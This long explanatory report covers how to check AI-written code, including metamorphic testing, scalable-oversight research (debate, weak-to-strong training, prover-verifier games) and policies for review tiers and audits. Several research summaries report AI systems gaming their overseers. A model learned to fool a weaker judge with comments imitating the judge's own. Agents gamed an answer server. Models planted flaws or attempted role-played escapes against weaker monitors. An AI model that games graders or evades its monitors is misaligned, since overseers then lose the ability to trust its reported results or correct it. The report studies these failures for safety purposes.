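The faulty program fails because its rate doesn't rise. The tester had to know where the threshold was, but not that the right answer was $2,168. A program that charged 11% and then 13% would pass both tests, so she would still want to work out a few answers in full.

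The payroll clerk could have caught the midnight defect the same way. If a night shift on a holiday starts an hour later and stays the same length, the pay should fall, because one fewer hour counts as holiday overtime. The original code paid double for the whole shift, so the pay would have stayed the same. Only someone who knew the overtime agreement could have written that relation.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 relations, then used them to test OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, on tens of thousands of invented taxpayers. They found faults, including missing eligibility conditions. For example, married people who filed separately could not claim a credit for low-paid workers in 2020, but the program didn't enforce this. The rule changed for 2021 and made them eligible, so the program became correct on this point without being edited, and the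 experts had to update the relation.

Checking relations between a program's outputs won't reveal a question that the program fails to ask. The same paper describes a study of 2005 tax software in which several programs never asked about tax relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina. The researchers found this by posing as taxpayers who qualified for the relief.

### Can people without technical training write these tests?

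In *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*, Poon, Kuo and colleagues (2014) report an experiment with five people who built spreadsheets for their jobs but had no IT training. After a one-hour lesson, the participants spent about an hour on each of five spreadsheets that contained real faults. They came up with 43 different relations that should hold between a spreadsheet's inputs and outputs. A third of these relations exposed a fault, and together they caught all six types of fault in the spreadsheets.

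Most of the relations were simple. One spreadsheet averaged pollution readings from several cities, and participants noted that doubling every reading should double the average, while reordering the readings shouldn't change it. Suppose the readings are 10, 20 and 60, but the formula leaves out the last city and gives 15 instead of 30. Doubling the readings doubles the result to 30, so the formula passes that check. Swapping the first and last readings changes the result from 15 to 40, which reveals the mistake.

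On average, each participant found less than half of the relations, and more than a third of the relations were found by only one participant, so it is worth asking several experts to work separately.

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how many metamorphic relations a tester needs. They compared metamorphic testing with tests that detect only crashes and with tests that check every output against the right answer. On average, three to six relations were enough to close 90% of the gap between those two kinds of test, and three testers could usually supply them. Relations about different properties of a program worked better than several similar ones.

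These testers were computing students working on standard algorithms, and most of the faults were small edits made by a tool. An accountant might do better in her own field, but the mistakes there are also harder to catch, because a misreading of the rules can affect the relation as well as the program. Even Liu's students, who had clear specifications, wrote a few wrong relations.

### Anthropic's study of coding sessions

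Experts also seem to get more out of directing coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precise the user's directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce and caught its mistake at month-end.

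The model also judged whether the user had achieved her goal. Anthropic counted a success as verified if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. The comparison is between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by users in the same broad occupational group. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the field may be enough.

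Occupation made less difference. The model inferred it from clues such as file names and vocabulary, which worked for about 70% of sessions. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. When Anthropic included partial successes, the two groups were almost equal, at 89% and 88%.

This is weak evidence that the software was right, because Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards or whether it worked. A model would probably have recorded the original overtime function as a verified success, since the function passed its tests.

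The two ratings also come from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, Claude may correct the user more often, which makes her look less expert. Experts may ask for more tests, which leaves more evidence of success. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about managers. They had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, but that may be partly because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

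### If AI matches these experts too

Models may soon know accounting or medicine as well as the people who check their software, though we can't predict when from METR's comparison of fields. They can already do some of the experts' work. Tizpaz-Niari's team wrote its relations by hand, but Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues had a model generate tests from the tax rules. Other agents in their system interpreted the rules and wrote and reviewed the code. On the hardest tax task, programs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model than current ones, passed an average of 85% of test cases within this system, compared with 31% when the model worked alone with step-by-step prompting.

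An organization shouldn't count on its experts staying ahead of models, because models can learn to interpret a written rule, calculate a payslip, think of edge cases and notice an implausible dose. Anthropic suggests that if expertise starts to make less difference to success, models are probably beginning to supply the judgment themselves. An organization can test this more directly by seeding mistakes in payslips or doses instead of code.

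Unwritten local knowledge may give experts an advantage over the model for a little longer. For example, a nurse may know that the night staff on her ward record insulin doses an hour late. She loses this advantage once someone writes down what she knows or gives the model the ward's records.

Checks against facts about the world will still work as models improve, because they don't require people to be more capable than the model. For example, people can check whether employees' bank accounts received the amounts on their payslips, or whether a patient's glucose stayed in a safe range. The facts have to come from a source that the program doesn't control. Accountants check that total debits equal total credits, but a program that omits a payment from both totals will pass. Comparing its records with the bank's would reveal the missing payment.

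However, such facts often arrive late. By the time a patient's glucose has fallen too low, she has already taken the insulin. A clinic can limit the harm by first trying a new calculator on a few closely monitored patients.

Some questions also have no right answer until someone with authority decides. An employer and a union decide whether hours after midnight count as holiday overtime, and a patient and her doctor choose her target glucose. A model can advise them or predict their choice, but its prediction doesn't bind anyone. Responsibility can also stay with a person. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite a 2013 US Tax Court ruling that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defense against penalties for an inaccurate return.

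Someone with the authority to set a rule can't necessarily check whether software follows it. The union can settle what the midnight rule is without knowing whether the code applies it correctly. But it can agree with the employer on a short list of shifts and the pay for each. Those cases remain a valid test of any program, however capable its author, until the two sides change the rule.

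## Using weaker models to check stronger ones

When the best available coding model writes a team's software, any other model that reviews it is weaker. A weaker reviewer can still be useful. At high effort, Haiku 5.5 accepted only slightly more of the wrong Django patches than Opus 5.5 did, at about a fifteenth of the cost. But Codex broke more than it fixed when it reviewed programs by Claude, the better programmer.

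Many experiments on scalable oversight use a weak model in place of a human judge because the model is cheap to run thousands of times. As with sandwiching, someone has to know the right answers in order to score the judge.

### How much the gap matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a weaker model that checks and a stronger one that tries to get past it. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The weaker side's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

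chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((stronger − weaker) / 400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. A gap of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 3.16), or 24%, and a gap of 400 gives 1/11, or 9%.

The ratings in this formula measure skill at the oversight task, which can differ considerably from general skill. Engels and colleagues measured general skill by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They rated each model separately as a checker and as an opponent in each game. In their account, skill at a task stays flat until a model is capable enough to attempt it, then rises with general skill, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one has more general skill.

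Suppose a checker has a 100-point advantage at a task over an opponent of equal general skill, and then faces an opponent whose general skill is 400 points higher. If the opponent's skill at the task rises by a quarter of a point for each point of general skill, it gains 100 points and the checker wins half the time. If its skill at the task rises point for point, it gains 400 points, which puts it 300 points ahead, and the checker wins only 15% of the time.

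Engels and colleagues estimated how often the weaker side would succeed in four games at a general gap of 400 points.

| What the weaker model has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Pick the right answer after two models debate | 51.7% |
| Identify the secret opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spot planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

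Debate's 51.7% is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing between two answers, though it is far higher than the other results. The clearest evidence that the task matters more than the gap in general skill comes from the models actually tested, which spanned 274 points. If only general skill had mattered, the weakest checker would have beaten the strongest opponent about 17% of the time. In the code game, however, even the strongest opponents didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest checkers.

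The two sides also gained different amounts from general skill. In the code game, opponents improved a lot and checkers improved little, which is why the estimate falls to 10.0% at a gap of 400. In debate, judges improved while debaters stayed about the same. A team therefore can't predict much about how well its reviewer will do from the reviewer's gap behind the author on a general benchmark alone.

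All four estimates assume the best possible chain of checks, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed. If the task favors neither side and skill at it rises point for point, two steps of 200 points succeed 24% × 24% ≈ 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a single step of 400. If the task favors the checker by 400 points, two steps succeed 76% × 76% ≈ 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one. Adding intermediate models helps only if the task already strongly favors the checker.

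The models are old, ranging from a small Llama model to an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, and a 400-point gap is wider than any Engels and colleagues tested. The 10.0% includes wins where the checker's opponent failed to produce a working flaw, so it isn't a detection rate. A model that plants a flaw on purpose can try to choose one the checker will miss, so a weaker reviewer may catch ordinary mistakes more often.

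### Debate

In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. In the payroll case, one model could argue that the new code is right and the other that it overpays a night shift. The judge would then only have to work out the pay for that shift.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had human and model judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read. The judges saw debates between models that had the text, and a tool confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% unaided to 88%, and model judges' from 48% to 76%. With consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, human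 judges scored 78% and model judges 54%. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Those judges couldn't see the text, whereas a code reviewer can usually read the code and still not see what is wrong with it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks, and in most of them nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the judge couldn't see the source text. On the other tasks, it helped little or not at all.

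In another experiment, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and the judge found the consultant equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. A reviewer who asks a model to explain its own code change is in much the same position as the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming contest problems and a set of logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution, a second copy of it argued that the solution was right or wrong, and a weaker model judged it. Judges did better when they heard from both copies than when they heard only from the first in one of three pairs of models on code and in both pairs on logic. The gain on code was 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt, on a score that combines how well the judge recognizes correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the benefit came from judges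 accepting fewer wrong answers.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In one of the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This closely resembles automation bias in people. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful ones. A single critique helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals, so using just one may save money.

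People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known science and technology. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and didn't improve after consultancy. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor with only two possible answers, and none of the claims involved reviewing code.

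Debate might help more while a model is still in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model to score a stronger model's answers to math problems. When the stronger model answered alone, it learned to game the judge, for example by adding comments made to look like the judge's own. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

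When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the known answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the two. The critic had to be limited to 150 words because otherwise it learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

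A weaker model can also help train a stronger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model labels examples and a strong model trains on those labels, including the mistaken ones. For code review, the examples could be code changes labeled "correct" or "wrong". The hope is that the strong model has already learned some of what makes code correct, and that training on the labels leads it to use that knowledge instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

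Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible student − teacher)

The best possible student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible student 90%, the training has recovered half the gap.

This should work better when the teacher's mistakes are scattered. If the teacher mislabels every night shift the same way, the student may learn the wrong rule. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. The teacher has to do well on new examples and have realistic confidence, and too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

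In April 2026 Anthropic reported a project in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a stronger model using a weaker one as its teacher (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the strong student trained on correct answers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and both the teacher and the student were small models.

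The methods worked less well elsewhere. The closest test to code review was judging whether solutions to programming problems were correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on math but only 47% on code, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method made the results on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which could easily be chance. Their attempt was limited, so better results at that scale are still possible.

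The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the right answers and returned a score. The supervisor of a superhuman programmer would not have this help. Some agents learned to game the server. On the coding task, agents got the labels by running the programs against tests, without using the teacher. The researchers disqualified such results, but a code reviewer who can run the program should test it this way.

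### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train the stronger model to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution got slower and made more mistakes.

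The researchers then added a much smaller model as a verifier and repeated these steps:

1. The verifier trains to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model trains in two roles. In one, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the other, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

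Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions from the first role, although the training had used only the small model as a judge. However, the model trained for correctness alone solved more problems.

In the earlier experiment, rewarding a model for passing two simple tests made its wrong programs more misleading. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by also rewarding the first role for being right and by repeatedly retraining the verifier. Their method therefore needs training problems with known answers. The verifier also has to be the right size. Training worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the main model. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the main model stopped getting harder to fool.

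A payroll company can't retrain a commercial model this way, but it could use the same idea. A smaller model could read the new pay function and predict the result for a few shifts, and the author would have to simplify the code if the predictions were wrong. This is untested, and it would sometimes reject correct code that is complicated for good reason.

### Contradictions between answers

Even when nobody can grade a model's answers, a contradiction between two of them can reveal an error. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea behind metamorphic testing to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning, so the program's evaluation should stay the same.

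The chess engine Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 positions, two evaluations that should have agreed differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%. A beginner can see that at least one of two conflicting evaluations must be wrong, though not which one. Searching for contradictions found up to nine times as many as sampling positions at random.

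A team could do the same with an AI code reviewer by renaming the variables in a change or reordering its functions without affecting what the code does. If the reviewer approves one version and rejects the other, even a payroll clerk could spot the conflict, which means one verdict is wrong and someone should look more closely.

Agreement between repeated reviews by the same model is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer that approved everything would never contradict itself. Opus 5.5 repeated every verdict when it reviewed some of the Django patches again, but it had accepted nearly half of the incorrect patches in the full experiment.

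### When a weaker judge helps with code

A weaker judge is most useful when a claim is easier to check than to produce, when the claim can be split into parts the judge can handle, and when mistakes leave evidence the judge can see. Some claims about code meet these conditions much better than others.

| Claim | Easier to check than to produce? | Splits into parts? | Do mistakes show? |
|---|---|---|---|
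| This request retrieves someone else's payslip | Yes | It is a single step | Yes, when someone sends it |
| This proof shows that the refund function meets its specification | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes | Yes, the checker rejects the proof |
| The rewritten program behaves like the old one | Yes, for any one input | Mostly | Only on inputs that someone tries |
| This change has no defects | Usually not | Partly | Often only in rare cases |
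| This design will be easy to extend | Not clearly | Partly | Perhaps months later |

A judge can reject a change after finding one wrong payslip, but has to rule out every serious defect to approve it. Models seem to find judging easier than writing. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the strong models solved 60–74% of the problems and scored 76–91% when they judged solutions. But they were also better at judging in the two pairs where debate didn't help, so checking can be easier than writing for the strong model and still be too hard for the weak one.

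*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person should accept a model's answer only on the basis of checks it has passed, each with a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. If that maximum is one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing five of them. Checks on code are seldom that independent. For example, five tests written by the same person may all miss the same case, such as a time of exactly midnight.

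Splitting a change can hide conflicts between its parts, and it creates more chances for false alarms. A judge that wrongly objects to 2% of correct parts will object to at least one part of about a third of correct changes with 20 parts.

The weakest judges may still need disagreements broken into smaller steps. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement one step at a time instead of debating. This improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but stronger judges did about 3% worse than with debate.

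Some bugs show up in a program's output. A payroll bug, for example, can put the wrong pay on a payslip, where someone can spot it if they run the right case and know the right amount. Security holes and rare timing errors often leave no trace in ordinary use, so a weaker judge may need the stronger reviewer to demonstrate them.

Before relying on a weaker judge, a team can plant known defects in code and measure how often the judge is right alone, how often the stronger critic is right, and how often the judge is right after reading the critic's comments. If the judge accepts the critic's valid criticisms but also most of its false criticisms of correct changes, it is only repeating the critic, and the team could use the critic's verdict directly and save the cost of running the judge.

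## Deciding how much review each change gets

A team still has to decide which changes people should read, however good its AI reviewers are. Suppose a payroll software company receives 400 changes a day and has ten people who can each spend two hours a day reviewing them. If they split their time equally, each change gets three minutes. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers working alone spent 42 minutes on a small program and typically found half of the planted problems, so three minutes would achieve very little.

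### Sorting changes into tiers

The company can instead sort changes by how much harm a defect could do, how easily it could undo the damage, and how likely automatic checks are to catch the defect first. Anthropic uses similar criteria to decide when Claude can edit code without asking permission each time. For that, the specification should be tight, a mistake should have limited effects, and tests should already cover the code.

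| Tier | Typical changes | Who or what must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Pay calculations, bank transfers, access to personal data | An AI reviewer and a person who is responsible for that code and had no part in writing the change. The payroll office also approves examples of any new pay rule |
| Standard | Payslip layout, holiday-request forms | Tests, an AI reviewer and a second check that works differently, followed by a gradual release |
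| Low-risk | Internal reports, documentation | Tests and an AI reviewer |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its tier. A one-line edit to the overtime rate could underpay thousands of people, while 3,000 lines of new documentation could not. Strong checks can justify a lower tier. For example, if a rewrite is only meant to make the pay function faster, the company can compare its results with every payslip from the past five years.

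A change's author shouldn't choose its review tier. The simplest alternative is to assign tiers by file path, which some review tools already support. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count towards the approvals a project requires. Administrators can limit this option to certain paths, and any new edit cancels the approval.

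File paths can be misleading, though. A date function in a low-risk folder might determine which day a night shift belongs to. The sorting tool should check whether any critical code uses the function and put doubtful cases in the higher tier.

### Spending the reviewers' time

Suppose 40 of the 400 changes are critical and each gets 25 minutes. That takes 1,000 of the 1,200 minutes available. The other 200 minutes are enough to audit 20 of the remaining 360 changes, chosen at random, for 10 minutes each. Every reviewer then has four critical changes and two audits a day.

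If 2% of the 360 changes contain a serious defect, such as a form that loses holiday requests, and auditors catch half of the defects in the changes they read, they will find

20 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.2 defects a day

or one every five days. About seven a day will get through. Audits on this scale therefore do little to keep defects out, but they do show how well the automatic checks are working. If seven a day is too many, the company needs better checks or fewer changes. Auditing all 360 would take 30 reviewers.

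Tiers can even reduce the total number of defects that people catch. Suppose 2% of critical changes are also defective, and reviewers catch 15% of serious defects in three minutes, 50% in ten and 70% in 25.

| Serious defects caught per day (invented rates) | Three minutes each | Tiers and audits |
|---|---|---|
| In critical changes (0.8 present) | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| In other changes (7.2 present) | 1.08 | 0.20 |
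| Total | 1.20 | 0.76 |

With tiers, reviewers catch 0.44 more defects a day in critical code and 0.88 fewer in other code. Tiers are worthwhile if a critical defect does more than twice as much harm as a defect in other code, as one that causes a wrong bank transfer surely would.

### How many clean audits are enough?

After a few weeks without a bad audit, someone will suggest that a group of changes no longer needs people. The calculation for the payroll clerk's 300 clean payslips applies here too, except that auditors miss some defects. If a share p of the changes have a serious defect and auditors catch a share r of those, the chance of n clean audits in a row is

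(1 − p × r)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below p, the company needs about 3 / (p × r) audits that find no defects, where r is the chance that an audit catches a defect that is present. If the defect rate were p, that many audits would all come back clean only about 5% of the time. The company can estimate r by planting known defects and measuring the share that audits catch.

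| Claim about the defect rate | Clean audits needed if auditors catch everything | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 119 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 299 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 598 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At 20 audits a day, with auditors who catch half of the defects, supporting a claim of 1% takes 30 working days, and supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 300. If the auditors find one defect, the 1% claim needs about 950 audits instead of 598. The company can't ignore that defect or keep restarting the count until it gets a clean run.

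Most teams probably can't support a claim of 0.1%, because the author model or the AI reviewer will change before they finish the audits. Earlier audits are weaker evidence about the new model. Teams also have to audit each group of changes separately, since 598 clean audits of documentation are not evidence about holiday-request forms.

### Approval rules at Anthropic

The team behind Claude Code already lets AI review some changes alone. Willison (2026) interviewed two of its members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. An AI reviewer reads every change. For the most critical changes to the core of the product, a code owner (a person responsible for that part of the code) also reviews the change by hand. In the outer layers, the AI reviewer increasingly works without a code owner.

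Wu said this had taken more than six months. The team started with human review of everything, then removed it for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there". This is a sensible way to hand over the work, but the 100% can only include issues that somebody knew about. If the AI caught all 30 of 30 known issues, its true recall could still be as low as about 90%, and lower still if it tended to miss the same kinds of issues as the people who found those 30. Random audits after the handover would help find issues that both had missed.

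Anthropic gives its customers stricter advice, telling them to assign every file path a human owner and require that owner's approval before a merge. Requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub may count a bot's approval. New edits should cancel earlier approvals, nobody should be able to bypass the owner's approval, and agents should have no access to the owners' credentials.

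The owner uses the AI's findings to judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable, so she doesn't have to read all the code. Even at one minute each, approving the 360 less critical changes would take six hours a day, almost twice the time the payroll company has for audits. Approvals that quick could easily become rubber-stamping. Unless a law or contract requires a person to approve every change, the company would probably learn more from 20 proper audits.

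### A proposal for banks

Regulated companies may have less choice. According to Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, the Bank of Thailand requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for functions such as approving credit or transfers. Kang applies the same idea to the code behind those functions and proposes three levels of oversight:

- For code that affects functions the regulator singles out, a person approves the approach before the agent writes anything, and approves the result before deployment.
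- For most other code that affects customers, the agent writes and tests alone, and a person approves deployment.
- For internal code with low risk, deployment is automatic, and people step in only if monitoring finds a problem.

The sorting tool assigns each change a level of review based on regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity, but not test coverage. It is supposed to choose the strictest level when its classification is uncertain.

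The published algorithm contradicts Kang's claim that a higher risk never leads to less oversight. It assigns customer-facing changes to the middle level before it checks for uncertainty or for links to regulated functions. A customer-facing change one step away from credit approval therefore gets only the middle level, even though an internal change with the same link gets the strictest. A bank could fix this by running every check and using the strictest result.

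The rule for relaxing oversight is also weak. A group of changes can move down a level after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, provided there have been no anomalies, reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, and the compliance department agrees. If 5% of deployments went visibly wrong, there would still be a 36% chance of 20 clean ones in a row. Even if 14% went visibly wrong, the chance would be about 5%. A clean deployment is also weaker evidence than a clean audit, because it may be that nobody looked for defects. Kang's plan restores the stricter level as soon as monitoring finds an anomaly, which limits the damage from relaxing too early.

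Kang estimates that banks would keep about 91% of the speed they would have without such oversight. This figure is a weighted average that assumes 70% of tasks run at 98% of full speed, 20% at 85% and 10% at 55%. No bank had tried the system, so the estimate is weak evidence of what would happen in practice.

### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects often can't assign reviewers' time, because the reviewers are volunteers. Many rely on rules for contributors instead. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

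Debian, a volunteer project that produces a Linux-based operating system, voted in August 2026 on how to handle contributions made with AI. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight proposals, one of which would have banned such contributions. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* reports that the winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Under that proposal, contributors are responsible for whatever they submit and should understand, review and test AI output first. They should also discuss large automated changes with the project beforehand.

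Debian's rule doesn't allow a category of code that nobody has read. Contributors must check their code first and can't easily pass that work to the project's volunteers. But the reviewer still can't tell whether the contributor checked it.

### Who bears the cost of review?

The same October 2026 study asked 239 practitioners how AI-written changes had affected their reviews. (They are probably the same people Rahman and colleagues surveyed about blocking AI-written changes.) Since such changes became common, 77.8% had seen more changes needing review. Reviewers have extra work when the author leaves out the explanation, the tests or the name of someone who will maintain the code. Vague AI-generated descriptions made 64.9% of respondents more likely to defer or skip a review, and very large changes that the author hadn't split up did the same for 51.0%.

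Respondents also said how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed the automatic tests, without asking for more explanation.

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

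These answers describe what people say they would do, and Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft detected no such caution. The question about AI-written changes always came second and asked about *human* explanation, so it may also exaggerate the difference. Still, the answers suggest that reviewers already sort changes by risk in their heads. The largest drop was for reorganized code, where an author can supply much of the missing evidence by comparing the results of the old and new versions. A team could require this comparison before anyone spends time reviewing the change.

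### Stricter rules after outages

In March 2026, after outages in Amazon's online store, news reports said the company would make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeats this account from the Financial Times, along with Amazon's statement that it introduced no such rule and that none of the outages involved AI-written code. In the one incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

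NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a different measure at Amazon, a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to document changes to 335 critical systems and get two reviews before deployment. This doesn't conflict with the denial, since the rule depends on which system a change affects, not on whether AI helped write it. Sorting changes by system is also better because a person's mistake in a payment system can do as much harm as a model's.

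A second review takes a lot of time, however. At the payroll company, a second 25-minute review of every critical change would take another 1,000 minutes a day and require more than eight extra reviewers. If each reviewer catches 70% of serious defects, two would catch 91% if their misses were independent, but only about 80% if the correlation between their misses were 0.5. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as someone from the payroll office, would probably catch more of the defects the first one misses than another programmer would.

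### Staged release and rollback

A team can also limit the harm from defects that get past review. In a staged release, the team gives the new version to a few users, watches for problems and then gradually extends it to everyone else. If something goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous version. The Claude Code team releases features first to Anthropic's staff and some early customers.

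Suppose the payroll software pays 10,000 employees and the first stage covers 100 of them. A defect that affects 5% of employees is almost certain to affect someone in this group. If the company notices, it will have about five wrong payslips to correct instead of 500. But a defect that affects one employee in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first stage. The midnight defect wouldn't appear until the next public holiday.

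Some defects stay hidden longer than any normal staged release lasts. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a faulty fix that Microsoft made in July to servers in front of Microsoft 365. The servers could lock up under a certain type of load, but the fix ran worldwide for more than three months before the November outage. Microsoft says AI agents played no part in that outage. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, notes that a routine change also led to US flights being grounded that week, and that existing safeguards failed to detect or contain the problem in both cases. Testing under unusual loads might have helped in Microsoft's case, but waiting another week before the full release would not have.

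Rolling back a change restores the old code, but it can't reverse payments already made or retrieve personal data already exposed. The old version may not work if the new one changed how the database stores records. A team should practice a rollback before it uses "easy to undo" as a reason to put changes in a lower review tier.

### Who answers for code nobody has read?

Kang points out that a bank is responsible for the code it runs, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Within an organization, responsibility is harder to assign. The person who requested a change can answer for the request, and a code owner can answer for how that part of the program is maintained, but neither can honestly vouch for lines they haven't read.

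Someone should be accountable for the decision to accept code that no one has read. This person approves the rules for sorting changes, the number of audits and the defect rate the organization will tolerate. She needs the authority to slow down releases or hire reviewers, because otherwise she would take the blame for the results of a budget she doesn't control.

The team should record each change's tier, the reason for choosing that tier, the checks that ran and their results. If a holiday-request form later loses someone's request, the record will help show whether the company put the change in the wrong tier, skipped a check, or had decided to accept the risk of that kind of defect. Each cause needs a different correction, and perhaps a different person to explain it.

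### Keeping people able to review

People who review less code may gradually get worse at it, and newcomers may never learn how. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 27.7% of the respondents who gave a substantive answer about communication said they had become more direct or taught less when reviewing AI-written changes. A few had stopped writing long educational comments on code that looked like unedited AI output. Supporters of the proposed ban at Debian argued that newcomers who depend on AI don't learn how the project works, so they can't replace experienced developers who burn out.

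In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) expects junior developers to spend more of their time prompting models and doing the first check of the output, while senior developers concentrate on design and how the parts fit together. This is informed opinion based on eight sources, mostly blogs and other practitioner writing. The survey is better evidence that teaching has changed, but it didn't measure skill.

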